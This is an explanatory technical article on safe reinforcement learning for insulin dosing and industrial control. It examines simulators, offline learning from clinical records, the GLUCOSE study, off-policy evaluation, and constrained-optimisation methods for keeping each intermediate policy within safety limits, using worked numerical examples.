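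Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in clinical trials than in the first version of the simulator. A policy trained on that version could therefore learn doses that were too large but looked safe in simulation. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) describe the 2013 revision in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. It made insulin act more strongly as glucose falls and added glucagon. They also explain that, for the original simulated patients, reliable data on the spread of the parameters existed only for adults without diabetes, so the developers kept that spread and shifted some of the averages.

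Later versions filled other gaps, so it matters which one a study used. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, according to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator doesn't model physical activity, and uses another simulator based on data from 20 patients who ate and exercised under different scenarios. If the simulator leaves out exercise, a policy cannot learn from it that a dose suited to an evening at home may be too large after a long bicycle ride.

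### A simulated plant

Industrial plants differ too much to share a standard simulator, so engineers build a dynamic process model of each plant. They write equations for how each reading depends on earlier readings and control settings, then choose the constants that best reproduce the operating records. The chemical maker ENEOS Materials, for instance, prepared a distillation controller on a plant simulator.

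Fitting the constants is harder than it sounds, because operators choose their settings for a reason. Suppose that at a water plant the true relation, ignoring delays, is:

cloudiness after treatment = 0.1 × cloudiness of the river − 0.2 × chemical dose

On a clear day the river's cloudiness is 10, the operators add 2 units of chemical, and the treated water's cloudiness is 0.6. After a storm the river's cloudiness is 30, the operators raise the dose to 6, and the treated water's cloudiness is 1.8. If an engineer fits a model that predicts the treated water's cloudiness from the dose alone, it will estimate that each unit of chemical adds 0.3 units of cloudiness, because the dose rose by 4 and the cloudiness by 1.2. A policy trained on this model will switch the chemical off.

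These operators always dose in proportion to the river's cloudiness, so the records contain no two days with the same cloudiness and different doses. Adding cloudiness to the model therefore doesn't solve the problem. The engineer needs days when somebody changed the dose for an unrelated reason, or permission to make small deliberate changes within the normal range.

Operating records also contain few readings near a trip limit, because operators try to keep the plant away from it. Mistakes near the limit are the most dangerous, but a model fitted to these records is least reliable there because it has to extrapolate.

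### Learning from past records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on past decisions without making any new trials. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward if a patient in state s gets dose a and the policy chooses every later dose. They repeatedly move this estimate towards a target built from the recorded reward r and the next recorded state s′:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

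The maximum runs over all possible next doses a′, including doses that clinicians rarely gave, whose average scores can be misleading. For example, clinicians might have given 3 units of insulin to 80% of hospital patients with glucose at 220 mg/dL, with an average later score of −0.4. They might have given 9 units to another 1%, with an average score of +0.1, but only because those few patients were very resistant to insulin. The learner will then rate 9 units above 3 for every patient at that glucose level.

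For a dose that nobody gave, the network extrapolates a value, and there is no record to check it against. Because the formula always takes the highest estimate, it tends to select the values with the largest upward errors and pass them back to earlier decisions. A live learner would correct these errors by trying the doses on patients, at the risk of harming them, but an offline learner cannot.

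The usual remedy is to keep the policy near recorded practice. Conservative Q-learning does so by lowering the estimated value of doses that the policy favours and clinicians seldom gave. In its simplest form, the amount it subtracts is:

penalty = α × (policy's probability of the dose ÷ clinicians' probability of the dose − 1)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.02 and a policy equally likely to give 3 or 9 units, the ratio for 9 units is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so the penalty is 0.98 and the estimate falls from 0.1 to −0.88. For 3 units the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, which gives a tiny bonus and leaves the estimate at about −0.39. The learner now ranks 3 units above 9.

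If 9 units were better for some of these patients, the penalty would make it hard for the learner to identify that. A very large α produces a policy that does little more than copy the clinicians, including their mistakes. RL-DITR's training involved a similar compromise.

### The GLUCOSE study

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a fixed policy that recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after heart surgery. The team trained it with conservative Q-learning on 5,228 patients from one hospital. The network also learned the spread of possible outcomes, so that it could account for rare episodes of low blood sugar. The team tested GLUCOSE on another 920 patients from the same hospital and, for external validation, on 649 patients from a database of 208 US hospitals.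 No patient in the study received the doses it recommended.

The reward was highest, at 0.2 per hour, when glucose was between 140 and 180 mg/dL. It fell to −1 below 70 and at 220 or above, and a small penalty grew with the square of the insulin dose. With the study's discount factor of 0.67, a patient who stayed between 140 and 180 without insulin would score about 0.6 in total. On the 920 test patients, GLUCOSE had an estimated score of 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians who had treated them. On the external patients, the scores were −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians.

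The clinicians' scores come from recorded glucose readings, while the GLUCOSE scores are predictions. To make them, the team used fitted Q evaluation, training a separate value function on the records to predict what would follow if GLUCOSE chose every dose. Clinicians had given exactly the recommended dose only 27.3% of the time in the internal test and 20.3% in the external one. For most hours, the method therefore had to estimate the effect of a dose the patient did not receive, the same weakness that makes offline learning overrate rare doses.

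The team also weakened the internal result by training 200 models and keeping the one with the best estimated score on the 920 test patients, so those patients no longer provide an independent test. On the external patients, the advantage over clinicians shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. The team calculated the published confidence intervals by resampling patients, so the intervals show how much the result depends on who was in the sample, but not whether the value function was wrong about untried doses. The team also had to leave 4,838 patients out of the external test because their records didn't give exact drug doses.

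The reward is also a reason for doubt, because it scores a reading of 100 mg/dL at −0.49 and a reading of 200 at −0.40, although the study counts the first as in range and the second as high. Intensive care guidelines do favour 140 to 180, but the reward penalised clinicians who aimed for 100 and reached it, so part of the gap may reflect different glucose targets. Like RL-DITR's reward, it gives every reading below 70 mg/dL the same minimum score.

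Desman and colleagues also had two senior endocrinologists choose hourly doses for ten patients from each data set, with access to the whole day's glucose readings. GLUCOSE, which had no access to later readings, differed from their average dose by 0.9 units per hour in the internal group, compared with 1.97 for the doses actually given. In the external group, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two other specialists then rated the regimens without knowing their source, and scored GLUCOSE as at least comparable to the clinicians on safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

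That is decent evidence that the recommendations look sensible to specialists. But it comes from only 20 patients, and nobody observed what the recommended doses would have done, so the experts and the policy could be making the same mistake. The average difference can also be small even when one hour's dose is dangerous. A policy that matches the experts for 23 hours and gives 10 units too many in the 24th has an average difference of only 0.42 units.

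Patients whose actual doses were close to what GLUCOSE recommended spent the most time in range, but this may be because stable patients are easier for both clinicians and the policy to dose. Desman and colleagues call for running the policy silently alongside current practice, followed by a clinical trial.

Predicted outcomes can mislead if they are not interpreted carefully. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a policy on records of 12 people and describe its glucose control as effective, but the mean of 80 mg/dL and 64% of time in range that they report are model predictions, not patient outcomes. The figures are also alarming. If both describe the same predictions, many of those predictions must be lows, because the mean would be at least 109 mg/dL if the 36% out of range were all highs. At least 16% must be below 70 mg/dL, which is four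 times the consensus limit.

### Off-policy evaluation by hand

Importance weighting is another way to estimate a new policy's results from old records. It gives more weight to patients whose recorded doses the new policy would have been likely to choose. A patient's weight is the new policy's probability of giving that patient's whole sequence of doses, divided by the clinicians' probability of giving it. Here are five invented patients who each received two doses:

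| Patient | Clinicians' probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Time in range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.8 | 70 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.6 | 60 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.2 | 80 |
| D | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.4 | 50 |
| E | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 20 | 95 |

The weighted estimate is the sum of each outcome times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. For the first four patients that is (56 + 36 + 96 + 20) ÷ 3.0, or 69% in range, slightly above their plain average of 65%. Including patient E raises the estimate to 2,108 ÷ 23, or 92%.

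The jump comes entirely from one person, who received two doses that clinicians rarely gave and did well. If E had spent 40% of the time in range instead of 95%, the estimate would have been 44%, and the new policy would have looked worse than the clinicians. The effective sample size makes this dependence visible:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For patients A to D, the effective sample size is 3.0² ÷ 2.6, or about 3.5 out of 4. Adding E reduces it to 23² ÷ 402.6, or about 1.3 out of 5, so the estimate is now based on little more information than a single patient would provide.

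Long treatments make the collapse almost certain, because the ratios multiply. A policy that is 1.2 times as likely as the clinicians to give each of 24 hourly doses produces a weight of about 80, and one that is 0.8 times as likely produces a weight below 0.005. If a policy always gives one exact dose, as many do, every patient who ever received a different dose has a weight of zero. GLUCOSE matched the clinicians about 27% of the time, so if matches were independent, about 2% of patients would match for three hours in a row and almost none would match for a day. This is partly why researchers use methods such as fitted Q evaluation, which replace the widely varying weights with a learned model, although the model's errors are harder to see.

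Two more problems don't show up in the effective sample size. The clinicians' probabilities are estimates, and they will be wrong if clinicians acted on something that nobody recorded, such as a patient's appearance. And if clinicians never gave a dose that the new policy would give, the sum will include no record of its effect, however harmful the dose is.

### Starting from the existing controller

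A learner can also begin with a treatment that already works and adjust only a few of its numbers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from the standard mealtime calculator and had a network choose three multipliers, g₁ to g₃:

dose = g₁ × carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + g₂ × (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − g₃ × insulin on board

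With every multiplier at 1, this is the ordinary calculator. The team trained a general policy on an average simulated patient, adapted it to each of 20 other simulated patients over six simulated months, and tested it for three more. In adults, time in range rose from 74.1% to 80.9% and time below range fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. In adolescents, time in range rose from 54.9% to 61.6%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be smaller in real patients than in simulation, and that six months of training data may be hard to obtain.

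Even with limits on the multipliers, a policy can recommend more than twice the ordinary calculator's dose. Zhu and colleagues allowed each multiplier to vary from 0.2 to 2. For a 60-gram meal eaten by someone at 160 mg/dL, with a target of 120, a carbohydrate ratio of 10, a correction factor of 40 and 1.5 units on board, the ordinary calculator gives 6 + 1 − 1.5 = 5.5 units. Doubling the meal and correction terms and multiplying the insulin on board by 0.2 gives 12 + 2 − 0.3 = 13.7 units, and the extra 8.2 units could lower glucose by 328 mg/dL. The 0.2 multiplier removes most of the protection against stacked doses. Zhu and colleagues also mention keeping the dose within 30% of the calculator's, which here would allow about 3.9 to 7.1 units, a far safer range for a policy that is still learning.

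Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, adjusted the basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio once a day. Each simulated patient began with four days of standard treatment at the settings a physician would have chosen. After that, half of each daily change came from the learned rule and half from a cautious fixed rule, with a small random amount added for exploration. When meal estimates contained errors, the simulated children spent about 21% of the time below 70 mg/dL under standard treatment and 1.3% with learning. Adolescents also had fewer lows with learning, but their time in range dropped from 86% to 82%.

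These figures cover only the last five days of each run and leave out the first five days of learning, when a live patient would have received doses from the least tested versions of the policy. Daily changes can also build up. A rise of 10% a day nearly doubles the basal rate in a week, so the controller must limit the total change from the original setting as well as each daily change.

*Forecasting accuracy is not enough* cites a six-month randomised trial in real patients that improved time in the target glucose range by retuning the settings of automatic insulin systems every two weeks, using a simulated copy of each patient.

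### Comparing the starting points

| Starting point | Data needed | Errors it can hide | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Detailed measurements to set the constants for varied people or for one plant | Anything the equations omit, such as exercise or slow filter wear | Lows or alarms in early live use that never occurred in simulation |
| Past records | Many complete records in which similar cases received different doses | Unrecorded reasons for a dose, and the effects of rare doses | A high predicted score that rests on a few patients or shrinks at another site |
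| Existing controller | The current settings, plus days to months of data from the same person or plant | Faults in the baseline, and slow drift within the permitted range | Settings that keep moving one way or stay pressed against a limit |

For live learning, the existing controller is usually the best starting point because it has already been used on real patients or a real plant, and operators can return to it. Simulators and past records are more useful for deciding which of its settings to adjust and for rejecting bad policies early.

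### What to document before live use

A treatment already in use can still be unsafe. Simulated adults on the standard calculator that Zhu and colleagues started from spent 5.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, over the consensus limit of 4%. Daskalaki and colleagues excluded two of 100 simulated adults from one experiment because their glucose had fallen below 40 mg/dL during standard treatment. A hospital has to keep such patients in the baseline's record and list every severe low, the conditions in which it happened and how often staff stepped in, because later versions of the policy will be judged against that record. A plant needs a similar record of alarms, trips and manual interventions.

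The permitted dose range should be written down in units of insulin or chemical, not just as limits on a policy's internal settings. GLUCOSE could recommend at most 10 units an hour, a cap the team chose partly because only 2.29% of recorded doses were higher, and physicians decided on any larger doses. Because that cap still allows 40 units in four hours, a second limit should cover everything given while earlier doses are still acting. At a plant, the equivalent is a limit on how far and how fast a setting can move from its baseline.

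The last document is a list of tests on people and conditions absent from training. Designers have to set aside whole patients, because readings from one person resemble each other and a random split would put some in both the training and test sets. Zhu and colleagues tested each personal policy on new days of the same simulated patient, which suits a policy meant for that patient but doesn't show how it would treat anybody else. Kwon and colleagues found that policies that stayed within their safety limits on training patients could still exceed them on unseen simulated patients. For a plant, the tests might cover a spring thaw, a new raw material or a restart after maintenance. The list also needs to include any condition that nobody could test, with an instruction to return to the baseline when it occurs.

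## Keeping every intermediate policy within the limits

Once the baseline and its permitted dose range are on record, a live learner can start to change the policy. Call the baseline π₀ and the versions that follow it π₁, π₂ and so on. If J_c(π) is the expected total cost of policy π and d is the limit on it, the requirement is:

J_c(πₖ) ≤ d for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, define safe exploration in essentially this way and compare it with the guarantees of other algorithms. Most of the algorithms they list bound only the average violation across all versions, and one guarantees the safety of only the last version. A bound on the average does little to protect a patient. If one version causes 2% time below range and the next causes 6%, the average meets the 4% limit, but anyone treated with the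 second version spends nearly an hour and a half a day below 70 mg/dL.

### Which limit, and for whom

The condition above limits an expected total, so limits that must hold at every moment or with a stated probability need their own formulas. Let g(s) be a number, such as 54 minus the glucose reading, that is positive whenever state s breaks a limit.

- Every moment: g(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t
- On average: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d
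- With a stated probability: Pr( g(sₜ) > 0 at any time in the period ) ≤ p

A treatment may need several limits at once. Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, describe a policy that must keep every dose under a maximum and the probability of death under a threshold.

The length of the period that a probability limit covers matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues limit the chance that a single action fails a safety check. If that chance is 0.1% for each five-minute dose and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a day of 288 doses is about 25%. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that most research sets no limit on the tail of the cost, meaning the rare runs in which the cost is very high.

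A probability limit is an average limit with a cost of 1 for any run that contains a violation. When costs cannot be negative, setting d to zero turns an average limit into an every-moment limit, because even a rare violation would push the average above zero. Several methods described later work only if the policy can stay some distance below d, which is impossible when d is zero and costs cannot be negative.

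Designers also have to decide whose cost they are limiting. Suppose a shared policy treats 100 people, of whom 90 spend 2% of the time below range and 10 spend 15%. The average is 3.3%, which meets the 4% limit, although ten people have low glucose for more than three and a half hours a day. A limit for each patient is stricter:

J_c,i(πₖ) ≤ d for every patient i and every version k

It also needs far more data, because another patient's readings say little about whether this one is within the limit.

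### Safe now, or able to stay safe

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that meet every limit now, from a policy's feasible set, the states from which that policy will keep meeting them. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also defines the maximum feasible region as every state from which at least one policy could stay within the limits.

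The invented example of stacked insulin doses shows the difference, with 54 mg/dL as the lower limit. At 14:00 glucose was 200 and no insulin was active. That state was outside the naive policy's feasible set, because the policy went on to drive glucose down to 36, but it was inside the feasible set of the policy that subtracts insulin on board. By 16:00 glucose was 145, with about 2.1 units still to act. With no further doses, glucose would have settled at about 60, so the patient was still inside the maximum feasible region. The naive policy then gave another 0.6 units, which took the patient out of that region, although the 17:00 reading of 104 was still in the safe set.

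At 16:00, a dose of zero was acceptable but a dose of 0.6 was not, which is why a feasible zone consists of state-action pairs.

A learner can quantify this idea with the constraint decay function, γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation under the current policy. The value is zero if there is never a violation. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, the naive policy scores 0.58 at 14:00, 54 steps before the first reading below 54, and 0.83 at 17:00, 18 steps before it.

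Papers use "feasible policy" in different senses. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), it means a policy whose expected costs are within their limits. Hao and colleagues call a policy feasible if it stays safe from at least one starting state, so a feasible policy could still harm almost all patients who start in other states.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return to a chosen home state, such as a helicopter on the ground. A policy is δ-safe if, when somebody stops the experiment at a random time, a return policy can reach the home state with at least the chosen probability δ. For insulin, the home state might be steady glucose in range with no excess insulin active.

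Their counterexamples show that a list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. For example, a single correction dose can be harmless, but the same dose every hour can be dangerous. Planning with an average model isn't enough either. Suppose a patient's correction factor is equally likely to be 20 or 80. Using the average of 50, 2 units should lower glucose from 200 to a safe 100, but the true result is either 160 or 40.

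Having a way back in every possible case is also not enough if nobody knows which case applies. When glucose stays high after a dose, the pump's tube may be blocked and the patient may need more insulin, or the insulin may be absorbing slowly and the right response is to wait. Choosing the wrong response does harm. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with probability δ across all the possibilities. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can calculate.

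### Lagrangian penalties

A common way to handle a cost limit is to convert it into a penalty that adjusts itself. The learner maximises the first expression below, and after each version it updates the weight λ with the second:

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

λ ← max( 0, λ + α × (J_c(π) − d) )

Here J_r is the expected total reward and α is a learning rate. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how strongly the cost counts against the reward. The update raises the weight after a version exceeds the limit and lowers it after a version stays below the limit.

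Suppose the learner can choose between two policies. The bold one gives 75% time in range and 6% below range, and the cautious one gives 70% and 2%. The reward is time in range, the limit on time below range is 4%, λ starts at zero and α is 0.25. The bold policy scores higher while λ is below 1.25, because it adds 5 points of time in range and only 4 points of time below range.

| Version | λ during training | Policy chosen | Time below range | λ afterwards |
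|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bold | 6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Bold | 6% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | Bold | 6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Cautious | 2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Bold | 6% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | Cautious | 2% | 1.0 |

The last two rows then repeat. After 100 versions, time below range has averaged 4.04%, very close to the limit, but 51 of the versions broke it. A smaller α would slow the switching but prolong the initial run of violations. With α = 0.05, the first 13 versions would all be over the limit. Real policies can usually move gradually between bold and cautious, so their swings may be smaller, but they have the same cause, which is that the penalty rises only after a version has already done harm.

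Kushwaha and colleagues add that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to choose between actions at random. Here, that could mean choosing between the bold and cautious policies by coin toss, which gives 4% on average. With one toss per patient, about half of the patients get a policy that breaks the limit.

Achiam and colleagues saw this behaviour in simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. A four-legged robot trained with Lagrangian updates stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then jumped faster than λ could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting λ at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

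Fixed penalties were no easier to set. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot committed very large safety violations, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Researchers using a simulator can correct a bad weight by restarting the training, but with patients each attempt would be another round of treatment.

### Limiting each step

Constrained policy optimization, the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, tries to satisfy the limit at every update. It works as follows:

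1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from those records how small changes to the policy would alter its expected reward and cost.
3. Among the changes whose estimated cost stays within d and whose distance from the current policy is at most δ, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. Check the choice against the recorded data, and shrink the change if it fails.
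5. If no change can meet both conditions, make one that only reduces the cost.

The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies spread their choices among the possible actions. Here δ is the step size, not Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level. If a policy picks each dose from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, a step size of 0.01 lets the centre of the curve move by about 0.07 units when it moves equally in every state. But because the distance is an average, the centre can move by about 0.7 units in a state that makes up 1% of visits if the policy changes only there. A small average step can therefore include a large change in a rare and possibly dangerous situation.

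The cost estimate in step 3 assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, which is only approximately true. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how badly this can go wrong:

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest difference, across all states, in expected later cost between letting the new policy choose the next action and letting the old policy choose it, with the old policy choosing every action after that. One factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other appears because a single changed action can alter every state that follows.

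With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the calculation is:

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01² = 0.1414 × 0.099 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 140

The bound therefore allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each reading adds at most 1 to the cost, the largest possible discounted total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, reached when every reading is below range, so the guarantee rules out no policy. Reducing the permitted excess to 1, or about one percentage point of time below range, would require δ to be about 20,000 times smaller if ε stayed the same. In practice ε shrinks with the step, so δ would not have to shrink as much.

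The bound gets looser as the policy looks further ahead. With γ = 0.999 and the other numbers unchanged, it allows an excess of about 14,100, even though the maximum total is 1,000. Time below range is a long-run average with no discounting, and *ACPO* (2023) notes that a bound of this kind becomes useless in that case. The bound it uses instead depends on how thoroughly the system mixes between its possible states.

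The method can still work well when the bound is loose. In the robot experiments, constrained policy optimization kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly on it in the simpler tasks. Achiam and colleagues improved adherence further by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards. But with a loose bound, the evidence for safety during learning comes from experiments on simulated robots, and a cost that stays close to the limit can still exceed it slightly.

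The method also assumes that the first policy meets the limit and that the estimates are accurate. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the original guarantee relies on exact gradients, but a learner on a live system has to estimate them from limited data. If an update produces a policy that breaks the limit, the recovery in step 5 begins only after that policy has been in use.

### Staying inside with a log barrier

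A log barrier makes the limit felt before the policy reaches it. The learner maximises:

J_r(π) + η × log( d − J_c(π) )

The difference d − J_c(π) is the slack, the room left under the limit. As the slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which increasingly discourages a learner that starts inside the limit from crossing it. The constant η sets how early this effect begins.

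In this objective, the marginal penalty for time below range is η divided by the slack. With η = 1, the penalty per point is 0.5 when the slack is 2 points, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.1. Suppose the policy can move smoothly between the bold and cautious versions above, gaining 1.25 points of time in range for each extra point below. It will then settle where the marginal penalty is 1.25, which leaves 0.8 points of slack and a time below range of 3.2%. Lowering η to 0.1 would raise time below range to 3.92%, giving slightly more time in range but much less room for error.

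The barrier alone can't stop a learner from jumping over the limit in one large update, so Ni and Kamgarpour reduce the step as the policy approaches the limit. Before each update, their algorithm cautiously estimates the slack and how quickly the planned change will use it up, and limits the step accordingly.

This caution requires more data. For a given accuracy, the number of sample runs needed to estimate the update grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack. Halving the slack therefore takes 16 times as many runs, and reducing it from 2 points to 0.5 takes 256 times as many. Over the whole training process, halving the acceptable shortfall from the best policy multiplies the data needed by about 64, compared with about 16 for the algorithm that guarantees only an average violation of zero.

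When there is one limit, the full formula also contains the term (1 − γ)⁻²², which alone is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. The formula is useful for seeing what slows learning, but no hospital could use it to decide how many days of data to collect.

The guarantee also holds only with high probability, and the chance of failure adds up over limits and updates. If each estimate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being off by more than its margin, 500 updates with two limits have a total failure chance of up to 1%.

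In Ni and Kamgarpour's own experiment on a small grid world, two competing algorithms also stayed safe throughout learning, but only after the researchers tuned the algorithms' step sizes by hand. The log-barrier method set its own step size, which is an advantage on a live system, where tuning by trial would mean trying unsafe settings.

### Widening a certified set

SafeOpt, a form of safe Bayesian optimisation, treats a policy as a combination of a few adjustable settings. It starts with at least one combination known to be safe and estimates, with a margin of uncertainty, how the others would compare with the safety limit. It certifies a combination only if it would stay within the limit in the worst plausible case. It then tries a certified combination that either might be the best or could help certify neighbouring ones. In 2015, its developers evaluated SafeOpt on therapeutic spinal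 cord stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to the spinal cord and the learner selects the stimulation.

An invented insulin example shows how certification works. A patient spends 2% of the time below range, and the limit is 4%. The estimate could be wrong by 1 percentage point. Clinicians are confident that each extra unit of insulin a day adds at most 0.5 points. If x is the number of units added:

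2 + 1 + 0.5x ≤ 4, so x ≤ 2

The largest certified increase is 2 units a day. The learner may choose a smaller one, but it can't choose a larger one until new data arrive. After each increase, the patient's time below range is measured again and the calculation repeated:

| Round | Measured time below range | Uncertainty (points) | Largest certified increase (units a day) | Days of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
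| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 68 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 153 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 271 |

The steps shrink because less slack remains each round, as with the log barrier. The last column assumes that time below range varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, that the days are independent and that the uncertainty is a one-sided 95% margin. Four rounds then take 517 days, or about 17 months. Each round also has a 5% chance that the estimate is too low even with the margin added, so the risk of at least one such error over four rounds could approach 20% without the stricter margins of a proper release test.

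The certification depends on the figure of 0.5 points per unit. The measurements so far suggest a slope of about 0.3 to 0.4, but they don't justify relaxing that figure, because they come from small doses. Lows can increase faster as average glucose falls, so the slope may be steeper later on. If the true slope during round 3 were 1.5, the certified 0.8 units would raise time below range from 3.2% to 4.4%.

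According to As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, methods of this family have been both safe and economical with data on real systems, but they are hard to scale beyond a few parameters. Their own algorithm, ActSafe, extends the idea to larger policies by learning a model of the system and keeping every version of it that still fits the data. It certifies a new policy if some policy already in the set satisfies:

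worst plausible cost of the certified policy + distance to the new policy ≤ d

This has the same form as the insulin calculation, with the distance in place of 0.5x. The distance grows quickly with the length of a run. For a day of 288 readings with 1 percentage point of slack, the formula permits a dose change only if it shifts the next reading by at most a hundredth of the typical random variation, or 0.1 mg/dL if readings vary by 10 mg/dL. The practical version of ActSafe replaces the exact calculation with neural-network approximations. On difficult simulated benchmarks, it had significantly fewer violations than other methods, but not zero.

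ActSafe also spends its first phase on the certified policies whose effects are most uncertain, even if they don't seem best for the task. As and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a learner that only follows the reward may never certify the region where the best policy lies. In a clinic, this would mean giving a patient a dose mainly to learn from it. Even if that dose is within every numerical limit, the patient may still need to consent to it.

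### Enlarging the region of safe states

Other methods work directly on the set of states from which a policy can stay safe. Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration repeatedly evaluates the current policy, identifies the states from which it never breaks a limit, and then updates the policy. The update raises the reward in those states and reduces the risk of a violation in all others.

The region provably never shrinks from one version to the next, and it grows to the maximum feasible region. This addresses the weakness of Lagrangian methods, which guarantee nothing about intermediate versions. But the proof covers only systems with a finite number of states and no randomness. It also doesn't protect a patient outside the current region, where the policy is unsafe by definition and still improving. In experiments, the method had no violations on simple tasks and fewer than its competitors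 on complex ones.

Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose behaviour is partly unknown. Their model lists every next state that might follow an action, without assigning probabilities, and the feasible zone contains only actions for which every listed outcome is acceptable. The method alternates between finding the largest zone the current model allows and using data from inside that zone to rule out some of the listed outcomes.

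In a simple dosing version, a patient is at 200 mg/dL with no active insulin and no food or exercise to come, and the lower limit is 70. At first, we know only that one unit lowers glucose by 20 to 80 mg/dL. The largest dose that is safe in every case is (200 − 70) ÷ 80, or about 1.6 units. If data from small doses narrow the range to 35 to 45, the largest safe dose rises to (200 − 70) ÷ 45, or about 2.9 units. The process stops when the zone can't grow without a better model and no data from inside the zone can improve the model. At this point, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, the best dose may still lie outside the zone.

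The step from 1.6 to 2.9 units assumes that the effects of small doses reveal something about the effects of larger ones. Yang and colleagues call this kind of assumption continuity and prove that some form of it is necessary. Without it, data from inside the zone could never justify enlarging the zone. The listed outcomes must also include the true one every time. If exercise makes one unit lower glucose by 60 mg/dL one afternoon, the certified 2.9 units will take the patient to about 26 mg/dL. The experiments had no violations, but they used classic control tasks without randomness, where such surprises don't occur.

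Hao and colleagues instead aim for steady improvement. When the update that would raise the reward conflicts with the one that would lower the risk, their method removes the opposing part of each and combines what remains. With exact gradients and a small enough step, every conflicting update improves both reward and risk, and the risk reaches a low level after a finite number of updates. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the resulting policy stayed safe from every state tested and was on average 1.05% short of the best possible performance. However, intermediate policies can still exceed a safety limit while the risk is falling. For example, successive policies with 8%, 7% and 6% time below range would all exceed a 4% limit.

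### Whether dosing meets the conditions

All the methods that protect intermediate policies need a safe start. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a known first policy with some slack, As and colleagues assume a set of policies already known to be safe, and Achiam and colleagues' bound is useful only if the limit holds from the beginning. A patient's existing treatment can serve as the safe start unless it already exceeds the limit, as the standard mealtime calculator did in simulated adults. A clinician then has to reduce the episodes of low blood sugar before learning begins, and the theorems about staying within the limit don't apply until then.

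A designer could instead require each version to be no worse than the existing treatment. This would set d equal to the baseline's cost and leave no slack, so the certified increase in the worked example would be zero.

Older and high-risk patients most need protection but have little slack, because their limit on low glucose is 1% instead of 4%. If such a patient measures 0.5% with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, the worst case is already over the limit. Even an uncertainty of 0.5 points would leave no room for an increase. The learner could lower the dose, but then it would need a separate limit on high glucose.

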